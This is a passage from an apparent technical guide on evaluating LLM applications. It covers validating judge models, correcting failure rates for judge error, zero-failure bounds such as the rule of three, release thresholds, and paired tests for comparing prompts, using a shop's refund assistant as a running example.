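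Coverage is the sensitivity of the whole set of checks, and the false failure rate is 1 minus its specificity.

Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen on 84 summaries of medical calls and 100 product descriptions, giving it 16 human grades for each task. They compared it with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human help.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
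|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

Human input reduced the number of checks and improved those for product descriptions. One of SPADE's checks searched the descriptions for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used a judge model to decide whether the text was wholly positive. Still, EvalGen's checks missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries and wrongly rejected 39% of the good product descriptions. Its J was 0.23 for the medical summaries and 0.34 for the product descriptions. Judges built on today's models should do better, but a developer who had skipped the report card would not have known how weak EvalGen's checks were.

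In one study, nine practitioners who had built LLM products each had up to 40 minutes to create checks for an application that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Eight were pleased with the suggested criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings of whether the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8.

Part of the trouble was that participants' standards changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

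People also meant different things by the same words. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted "Nike" left out of the output entirely, while another wanted it kept without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the "#" character and so suited only the second participant.

### What drift means for fixing criteria in advance

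The study is limited evidence of how far standards drift in a real project, because its nine participants spent less than an hour on somebody else's task. A returns manager with a written policy starts with firmer criteria than someone seeing a set of tweets for the first time. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as common errors turn up in students' work.

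This seems to conflict with the advice to write a scenario's criteria before looking at any output. That advice is meant to prevent changes like the one in the proper-noun example, where replacing "all" with "most" raises the pass rate without improving the application. But someone who never revises a criterion can't respond to a failure that nobody foresaw, such as the unanswered question about the box.

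A sensible compromise is to revise the criteria early and then stop. The manager could grade 30 replies from development, changing the criteria whenever a reply shows that they are wrong or incomplete. One of the nine practitioners suggested looking at no fewer than 20. The shop then freezes the wording, regrades those 30 and runs the real test on new replies. If the criteria have to change later, the shop gives them a new version number and regrades old results before comparing them with new ones. Criteria taken straight from the policy, such as the amount of a refund, should change only when the policy does. Most legitimate drift will be in matters like tone and completeness.

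Drift is also a reason to use code wherever a criterion is exact. The practitioners preferred code for formats, counts and required phrases, and several distrusted their own grades on things like word count. They trusted judge models less because they could read and edit a short program but not a judge's reasoning.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the shop's judge reads 1,000 new replies and flags 12% of them. That is not the failure rate, because some flagged replies are good and some bad ones got through. Let f be the true failure rate. The judge flags bad replies at a rate equal to its sensitivity and good replies at a rate of 1 minus its specificity, so

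observed rate = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

Collecting the terms in f gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × f + (1 − specificity)

and solving for f gives

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated share of bad replies is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Of 1,000 replies, about 93 are bad. The judge flags 75 of these and 45 of the 907 good ones, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of the flagged replies are fine, so it would be a mistake to treat every flag as a failure.

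Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought it to judge models and worked out the uncertainty. In addition to the ordinary sampling error in the 12%, there is error in the sensitivity and specificity, since the shop measured them on only 40 bad and 160 good replies. If n is the number of replies judged, r the observed rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the variance of the estimate is approximately

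[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − f)² × c(1 − c)/160 + f² × s(1 − s)/40 ] / (s + c − 1)²

This comes to a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. Treating the judge as perfect would have given 12%, with an interval of 10% to 14%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, running each setting 10,000 times. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true value, except at a few settings where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

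Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the good replies, which are so common that a small change in specificity greatly changes the number of false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten replies of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

The correction depends on the experts' labels being right and on the judge making errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. The judge must also be better than chance, because the formula divides by zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Sampling error can push the estimate below 0% or above 100%. If the judge had flagged 3% of the replies, the estimate would have been −2.7%, which the shop would have to report as zero.

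### Whether the judge is worth the trouble

If experts have to label 200 replies anyway, the shop could use their labels alone. If they graded 200 randomly chosen replies and found a failure rate of 9.3%, the 95% margin would be ±4.0 percentage points, which is narrower than the ±5.1 from the judge and the correction. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judge models was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

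The two can also work together. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its tuned form, it starts from the experts' failure rate on the random sample and adjusts it:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the other replies than of the sample, the sample was probably lucky, and the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is and falls to zero if the judge is useless, so a bad judge does little harm. With 200 random labels and the judge's verdicts on 1,000 more replies, the shop's margin would shrink to about ±3.2 points.

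For a single estimate, the shop should prefer the combined method. But its labels have to come from the same population as the other replies, so next month's replies may need new labels. The main practical advantage of the correction formula is that it can reuse old labels even if the failure rate has changed, as long as the judge's error rates have not.

That condition often fails when the application changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% interval well below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (J was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), and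 dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but tripled the size of the gap.

The shop's J of 0.75 is far above 0.09, so its results would not go this badly wrong. But a new model may write in a style that the judge grades more leniently, so the shop should label some replies from each version before it trusts the comparison. Fiedler advises publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with any corrected result, and making a weaker claim when those figures look poor.

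### What judges got wrong in 2026

Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges with human graders on 242 voice-agent conversations, 120 about retail and 122 about telecoms. Three trained annotators scored every conversation using the same definitions as the judges. The judges' average scores were fairly close to the human ones for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but about twice as high for user experience. The widest gaps were on safety. In one set of telecoms conversations, the human average for handling irreversible actions safely was 0.98, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.18. The gap was much smaller in retail, where human scores were 1.2 to 1.8 times the judges'.

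The study compares averages, so it doesn't show which conversations the graders disagreed on or whether the people were right. It does suggest that a judge model can be reliable on one criterion and far off on another, so each criterion needs its own confusion matrix. Refunds are irreversible, so the shop should be especially wary of using a judge model to decide whether the customer agreed to one. If customers confirmed refunds with a button, code could check the trace instead.

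Luo and Gao's results show that a weak judge can go unnoticed for a long time. Meta's judges had been in production for more than a year before auditors first checked their combined verdicts against carefully reviewed labels, and each judge had looked acceptable by its own measures. For failures that were the agent's fault, J was −0.022, no better than chance. J rose to 0.550 over repeated audits, as Meta revised its guidelines, judges and labels. Human reviewers assisted by the judges scored 0.611. For gaps in a business's information, the judges scored 0.686 and the assisted reviewers 0.553, perhaps because a model checks long documents more thoroughly.

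A low J also makes progress look smaller than it is. If the error rates stay constant, the measured change in a failure rate equals J times the true change. With a J of 0.55, an improvement of 10 points would be measured as 5.5 points.

Meta got its best results by combining people and judges. A person and a judge grade each conversation independently, and a stronger reviewer settles disagreements after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning. For one agent, this method labeled task completion correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for judges alone and 67.9% for people alone. The gain was similar for a second agent. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because they come from one company's operations and have no confidence intervals.

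### Trusting a single verdict

An average can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. Someone deciding whether Mr Osei's conversation failed needs to know whether that one verdict is right. Asking several judges can still leave many verdicts wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took the majority vote of panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks. The majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Some of the errors on Chatbot Arena, at the top of that range, may reflect differences in taste, since that benchmark records what individual people preferred.

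Judges tend to make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Studies cited by Ba and colleagues found that judges favour the answer shown first, long answers, and text from their own model family. A panel may therefore be unanimous only because its judges share a bias. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose an answer that the human voter had rejected.

Ba and colleagues therefore built a score that predicts which verdicts are unreliable without using human labels. It combines three warning signs: a panel that is close to a tie, a judge whose confidence doesn't fit what the others' answers predict, and a verdict that shifts when the answers swap places or the instructions change. The unanimous mistake scored as very risky because its verdict was so sensitive to such changes. Among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, the majority was wrong on 6% to 24%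 of items. The score is good enough for deciding which cases a person should read first, but not for skipping the rest when the stakes are high. A shop with a single judge can use part of this method by running the judge again with the question reworded and sending the manager any reply whose verdict changes.

Keeping only the most accurate judges on a panel may be a mistake. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found on four benchmarks that using every judge, with weights learned from labelled examples, usually gave better confidence estimates than keeping the top few. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the software reverses its votes. Disagreement from weaker judges also helps identify difficult cases.

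Rewording a judge's criteria can cause new errors even when the change looks harmless. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports edits that passed the usual validation tests but cut a judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the kind of material it was meant to grade. The researchers searched for such edits on purpose, so that figure is a worst case. A good score on a public benchmark may not reveal the problem, but the shop can guard against it by rerunning the judge on its own labelled replies after every edit to the judge's prompt. This check matters even more if the judge's verdicts steer automatic changes to the application.

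### When experts disagree

All these methods treat expert labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts agree or have a procedure for settling differences. But experts can disagree even on a simple count. In one group of telecoms conversations in the voice-agent study, the three annotators counted how many turns the agent took to recover from an error, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

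Errors in the labels can make an accurate judge seem inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad and the experts mislabel 5% of each kind. They would label 5 bad replies good and 45 good replies bad, so 140 replies would be labeled bad. A perfect judge would flag only 95 of those 140, so its sensitivity would appear to be 68%. The correction formula would then change the judge's correct failure rate of 10% to 14%, the mistaken rate given by the experts' labels.

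High agreement between experts doesn't prove that their labels are right, either. Two reviewers who pass every conversation will agree perfectly, even if some of the conversations should have failed. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can drop while labels improve, when reviewers who had been giving nearly every conversation the same label start to notice the exceptions.

It is most useful to find out why graders disagree. At Meta, a disputed case can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge. At the shop, two people could grade the same 50 replies separately and then go through the ones they graded differently. Suppose the manager fails Mr Osei's reply for not mentioning the battery, and a colleague passes it because the policy doesn't mention it either. Both have read the reply correctly, but they disagree about what the assistant should be responsible for, and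 no grader can settle that. Until the shop decides, it should count such replies separately as disputed, because counting them as passes or failures would make the failure rate look more certain than it is.

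## How many scenarios are enough, and what a pass shows

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 200 scenarios and it passes all of them. Some customers will probably still get wrong answers, because 200 scenarios are a small sample of what people ask. The shop can calculate how high the failure rate could be even with no failures in the test.

### What 200 clean scenarios prove

Let f be the failure rate, and assume that the scenarios are independent, random examples of real requests. Each one passes with probability 1 − f, so the probability that all n pass is

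(1 − f)^n

If f were 5%, the chance of 200 passes in a row would be about 1 in 28,500, so the shop can rule that out. If f were 0.1%, the chance would be 82%, so the shop can't rule that out. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 200 scenarios pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.49%. For an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a week, that means up to about 150 failures a week. This bound assumes that the grader catches every bad reply. If the grader is a judge model that catches 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.9%.

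The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. This shortcut is called the rule of three and comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. They apply it to samples of more than 30 patients.

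Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the exact formula to plan a study's size:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − f)

In their example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. The shop would need far more cases because its target rate is much lower. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%, it needs 598 scenarios without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs 919.

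The rule of three applies only when no scenario fails. With one failure in 200 scenarios, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 2.35%, and with two it is 3.1%.

Treating the bound as a forecast would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. A shop that hired enough staff to handle 150 failures a week would probably hire too many. If the shop had begun by considering every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, its average estimate after the clean test would be 1 in 202, or about 50 failures a week. Another standard neutral starting point gives about 25. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from real knowledge, such as how often an earlier version failed. That makes sense for planning staff, but the upper bound seems safer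 for deciding whether to release, since a team keen to launch can easily talk itself into an optimistic starting point.

### Common set sizes

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher, but says there is no "magic number". The table applies the formula to these sizes and to two larger ones.

| Clean scenarios | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 conversations | Chance of catching a fault that affects 1 request in 100 |
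|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 | 63% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 | 87% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 19 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | almost 100% |

Thirty prompts are enough to find frequent faults. A fault that occurs in a tenth of all cases will appear at least once in a set of 30 about 96% of the time, so a set this size is useful while the assistant is changing every day. Even 200 prompts are weak evidence that an assistant that pays refunds is ready for release.

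The upper bound on the failure rate is higher for any one group of customers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If the shop ran five scenarios for each of its 60 combinations of request, product and situation, and all 300 passed, the overall bound would be 1%. For a single combination, such as refunds for faulty vacuum cleaners, the bound from five scenarios is 45%. The five scenarios don't show that the assistant treats vacuum cleaners and irons alike, though the shop may have good reason to think it does.

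### The Starter Kit's 10,000 prompts

A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts per risk category needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one failure, the probability is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. With f = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 prompts, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,100.

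The footnote refers to the main report on the Singapore pilot, but that report doesn't explain the difference. AI Verify Foundation printed the figure there without a calculation, in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. It may come from dividing 1 by 0.01%, which gives 10,000, the sample size that contains one failure on average at that failure rate. But some samples of that size contain two or three failures, and 37% contain none.

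The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that blind brute-force testing is impractical for rare failures. Two of the pilot's testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, so software can handle 92,100, but grading them is harder. A batch of that size would contain about nine real failures, and a judge model with a specificity of 95% would wrongly flag about 4,600 other cases.

### When scenarios don't match real requests

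All these bounds assume that the scenarios are a random sample of customer requests, but the shop deliberately includes scenarios about electric shocks, tests both sides of every deadline and writes messages that are likely to mislead the assistant. This helps find faults, but the share of these scenarios that fail is not the share of failures that customers will experience.

The shop can correct for this by weighting. It sorts the scenarios into groups, measures the failure rate in each, and multiplies each rate by the group's share of real conversations:

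overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_g f_g

Suppose a test of 200 scenarios came out like this:

| Kind of request | Share of real conversations | Scenarios | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 85% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Several orders, or close to the deadline | 14% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Tool errors and contradictory messages | 1% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The raw failure rate is 28 out of 200, or 14%. The weighted rate is 0.85 × 2% + 0.14 × 12% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 3.7%.

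The 95% margin on that estimate is roughly ±3.4 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the routine requests, which make up most of the traffic but only a quarter of the test. With 500 routine scenarios and the same failure rates, the margin would shrink to ±1.4 points. A shop therefore needs many routine scenarios to estimate its overall failure rate precisely.

The same problem would stop the shop from claiming a bound of 1.5% on its failure rate, even if all 200 of these scenarios had passed. Only 50 of them are routine, so up to 5.8% of routine requests might be failing, which alone would be 4.9% of all conversations. Adding the bounds for the other two groups would give 5.4%, but this is more cautious than 95% confidence requires, because it assumes bad luck in all three groups at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding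 pessimism in this way.

Before release, the weights have to come from old emails and chats, and people may write differently to an assistant. If requests with several orders or a close deadline turned out to be 28% of conversations instead of 14%, and the share of routine ones fell by the same amount, the estimated failure rate would rise from 3.7% to 5.1%. Weighting also can't account for kinds of request that are missing from the set, or for simulated customers being less difficult than real ones.

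### More scenarios or more runs

The assistant's answers vary, so the shop also has to decide how often to run each scenario. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The measured score then varies for two reasons: another draw would contain harder or easier questions, and the model may answer the same question differently next time. With n questions and K runs of each,

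variance of the average score = (variance between questions)/n + (variance between runs)/(n × K)

Running each question more than once reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds in this example.

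Suppose the shop has the budget for 300 runs, the failure rate is around 10%, and the variance between runs is twice the variance between scenarios, as in Miller's example. Running 300 different scenarios once each gives a 95% margin of ±3.4 points, while running 60 scenarios five times each gives ±5.2. Using more scenarios gives a more precise estimate, but somebody has to write them, and running a scenario once can't show whether the assistant handles it correctly every time. It seems reasonable to run most scenarios once and the important ones repeatedly.

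A tester who only reruns a fixed set can easily become overconfident. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that always answer a given question the same way. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Every rerun will show the same two-question lead, but on another 100 questions each score would typically change by about five. A tester can ignore variation between question sets only when those exact questions are what matters, as in a driving theory test with published questions.

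Lowering the temperature to steady the scores doesn't solve the problem either. Miller shows that if a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, lowering the temperature can make it always get the first right and the second wrong. In one example, this triples the variance between questions, which reruns can't reduce. IMDA suggests a lower temperature for an application whose results vary a lot, but that changes the product. The shop should choose the temperature its customers will get and test at that setting.

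### Related scenarios

Scenarios are often less independent than they look. The shop's 20 scenarios and their 100 harmless variants make 120 tests, but an assistant that misreads one delivery date will probably misread it in all six versions of that scenario. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of results from the same cluster:

clustered error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

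SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are the two scores, and s̄ is the average of all n scores. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If tests in a cluster tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

When Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled on a maths test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages, and rose by about a tenth on a third test with only three or four questions per passage.

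For clusters of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.5, the shop's 120 tests give about as much information as 34 independent ones.

Neither formula helps if every test passes, because all the scores are then equal and the calculated error is zero. The cautious approach is to count situations instead of tests. Twenty situations with no failures give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, however many variants or repeat runs the shop has made of each. The true figure may well be lower, but Li and colleagues found that Opus 5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which suggests that repeat runs add less than one might hope.

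Small sets also make fine distinctions unreliable. *Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), tests models with 50 adversarial prompts, each in four local settings, and sorts them into three bands by refusal rate, with boundaries at 84% and 88%. For a model that scores 86%, the 95% margin is ±4.8 points if all 200 answers are independent, and ±9.6 if the four answers to each prompt always agree. Both boundaries are only two points from the model's score, so a different selection of prompts could easily move it up or down a band. Comparing models on the same prompts is more precise than these margins suggest.

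### Setting the threshold

A threshold is the result that the application must reach before release. IMDA advises organisations to set it before testing, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the results. Organisations can still change it afterwards if they have evidence for the change and record it. The shop might tighten its threshold if the failures are worse than it expected, or relax it if staff would catch the failures before they reached a customer.

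The shop should also decide whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the upper bound. Suppose it wants a failure rate of no more than 2% and lets the assistant pass with up to four failures in 200 scenarios. An assistant with a true failure rate of 3% would pass 28% of the time. If the shop wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, it can't allow any failures in 200, because one failure puts the upper bound at 2.35%.

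Passing any threshold means less when the team can try repeatedly. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 200 random scenarios without a failure. If the team tests it on five fresh sets and reports the best result, the chance that at least one set shows no failures is 51%. More commonly, teams create the same problem by fixing the assistant until it passes a particular set. Those scenarios are still useful as regression tests, but the final test needs new ones, just as a judge's prompt needs a held-out set.

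For the worst outcomes, IMDA recommends hard gates, where a single failure blocks release. It sets the threshold at zero for illegal content and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. The shop would have a hard gate for reports of electric shocks, which must always go to staff. If the assistant passes 50 independent, realistic scenarios of this kind, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 5.8%. If one conversation in 2,000 reports a shock, the shop gets five such reports a week, and the assistant could mishandle about 15 a year. IMDA warns that an application can pass a hard gate and still produce the content the gate tests for in unusual cases. The shop would be wise to add a simple word search that sends any message mentioning a shock to staff, regardless of the model's output.

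Hard gates are a poor choice for minor faults. An assistant with a failure rate of only 0.1% would still fail a zero-tolerance test of 300 scenarios about a quarter of the time, and a team whose assistant keeps failing by bad luck will be tempted to rerun the test until it passes.

Where there is no obvious absolute figure, IMDA recommends comparing the application with similar ones, the underlying model, an earlier version or the people who did the job before. If the shop's staff get 3% of refund cases wrong, it could require the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate to be below 3%, which allows one failure in 200 scenarios but not two. The staff's figure has to come from the same mix of cases, graded in the same way, and it has a margin of error too. Even if the failure rates are equal, one group's failures may do more harm, for example if staff mostly forget to mention the return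 label while the assistant refunds the wrong order.

### Litmus and its 95%

Litmus, GovTech's testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. According to IMDA, the default threshold is 95% safe answers, which an agency can adjust. At the default, an application can pass with 80 unsafe answers out of 1,600.

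By the formula, 1,600 independent results with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.19%. With 80 failures, the upper bound is about 6%. A large set makes the measurement more precise but doesn't make the pass standard any stricter.

The Litmus prompts are deliberate provocations, so a 5% rate of unsafe answers is less alarming than it would be for ordinary requests. IMDA explains the threshold by saying that most users are benign and no application can resist every creative attack. An assistant as busy as the shop's would give 500 unsafe answers a week if it failed on 5% of ordinary requests. If one conversation in a hundred were a provocation like those in Litmus, the same rate would produce about five unsafe answers a week.

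The overall score also doesn't show where the failures are. If a quarter of the prompts concerned specialised advice and all 80 failures fell there, the application would give unsafe advice on 20% of those prompts and still score 95% overall. IMDA therefore wants an investigation of even a single failure on high-stakes matters such as harmful advice, whatever the overall score. It also advises against taking a pass at face value, because an application can be 99% accurate while the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. Reading 80 failures takes an afternoon, and an agency that skips it won't know whether they are minor or dangerous, such as wrong doses of medicine.

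## Comparing prompts and model versions

Suppose the assistant often doesn't mention the return label. A developer adds instructions to the system prompt to keep replies short and always say where to find the label. The shop needs to know whether the new prompt is better and whether it has broken anything that used to work. The same questions come up when a provider replaces the model.

### Running both prompts on the same scenarios

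The shop runs the old and new prompts on the same scenarios and keeps everything else the same, including the model version, the temperature, the simulated customers and the grader. The grader is easy to forget. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording a judge model's prompt changed its majority verdict on two or three of ten questions. A developer who edits the application's prompt and the grader's prompt on the same day therefore can't tell which edit moved the score. Alternating between the old and new prompts during the test also helps, because any change at the provider then affects both.

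Suppose 200 scenarios come out like this:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 162 | 8 |
| Old prompt fails | 18 | 12 |

The old prompt passed 170 of 200 scenarios (85%) and the new one passed 180 (90%), a gain of 5 percentage points. Both prompts had the same result in 174 scenarios, so only the other 26 help show which is better. In those 26, the new prompt fixed 18 failures and caused 8 new ones.

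Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 26 changes would be as likely to be a new failure as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test calculates the chance of 8 or fewer heads in 26 tosses, and doubles it to include equally uneven results in the other direction:

p = 2 × [C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 8)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.08

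A split at least this uneven would therefore happen about 8% of the time even if the edit made no overall difference, so the result narrowly misses the conventional 5% limit. With seven new failures instead of eight, p would be 0.04. If the shop ignored the pairing and compared 170 passes with 180 as if they came from different scenarios, p would be about 0.13.

The same net gain is stronger evidence when it comes with fewer new failures. Ten repairs with no new failures give a p-value of 0.002, while 50 repairs with 40 new failures give about 0.34. If the new prompt really repairs 9% of cases and breaks 4%, as in the example, the shop needs slightly more than 400 scenarios for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

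Some of the 26 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following tasks, and one result changed. In a separate run, ten results changed with an edited prompt. The shop can check for this variation by running its old prompt twice. The test also assumes that the scenarios are independent, so six variants of one situation shouldn't count as six repairs.

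### Reading the new failures

Whatever the value of p, somebody should read the eight conversations that failed only with the new prompt. The test counts every change equally, but the shop might have gained 18 reminders about the label and lost two correct refunds. Perhaps the assistant, told to be brief, stopped asking customers with several orders which one they meant. The developer could then keep the instruction about the label and drop the one about brevity. If the assistant had failed to pass on a report of an electric shock to staff in one of the eight, the hard gate would block release even if p were 0.001.

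To find out which of the eight are real, the shop can run each scenario ten more times with both prompts. It should count only the new runs, because it picked these scenarios for having failed once already.

The net change in a score often hides answers that got worse. Mitra and Mahmud compared original and rewritten prompts in nine combinations of model and task. In five of them, the number of results that changed was at least five times the net change. In one test, on whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, the rewritten prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, for a net gain of one out of 49 questions.

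### How much wording and format matter

The shop's edit gave the assistant new instructions, but a model's answers can also change when the prompt's meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, line breaks and the punctuation after a heading. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. They also tried 320 formats on 53 tasks with GPT-3.5. The gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points on the median task and 56 on the task with the largest gap. A developer choosing a format at random would usually see a smaller difference, because these figures compare extremes.

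*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity came from crude grading. Many earlier studies compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers, or searched its reply for exact wording. Either method can reject a correct answer. Hua and colleagues ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and graded the answers both with these older methods and with a judge model, which decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Code that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions was about as stable as the judge, so a carefully written program can avoid the problem too.

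They also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets, with each question asked under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but for more than a quarter of the questions the result depended on the template, and an average score can hide such changes.

Newer evidence on the other side is less clear than it looks. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used instructions that code can check exactly, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but its score was 18.3% lower, or about 78%, when it had to succeed on all ten variants of an instruction. Crude matching of meanings doesn't explain the drop, since the checks were exact. But a model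 that succeeded on 97.6% of variants and failed at random on the rest would also get all ten right only 78% of the time. Some variants also changed the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450".

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score answers to 132,000 prompts, 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions. The scores still varied between versions, so using a judge does not remove all sensitivity to how a prompt is written. However, the versions included spelling mistakes, irrelevant background and deliberately vague wording, which make a request harder to answer as well as different. Scores varied less for instructions with higher averages, perhaps partly because a score near the maximum has little room to move. Xie and colleagues recommend precise terms and explicit actions, such as "validate function parameters" instead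 of "check the inputs".

These studies suggest that a harmless rewording of the shop's system prompt probably won't change the overall pass rate much if the grader judges answers by their meaning, but it may change which scenarios fail. Small models are less predictable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently steadier.

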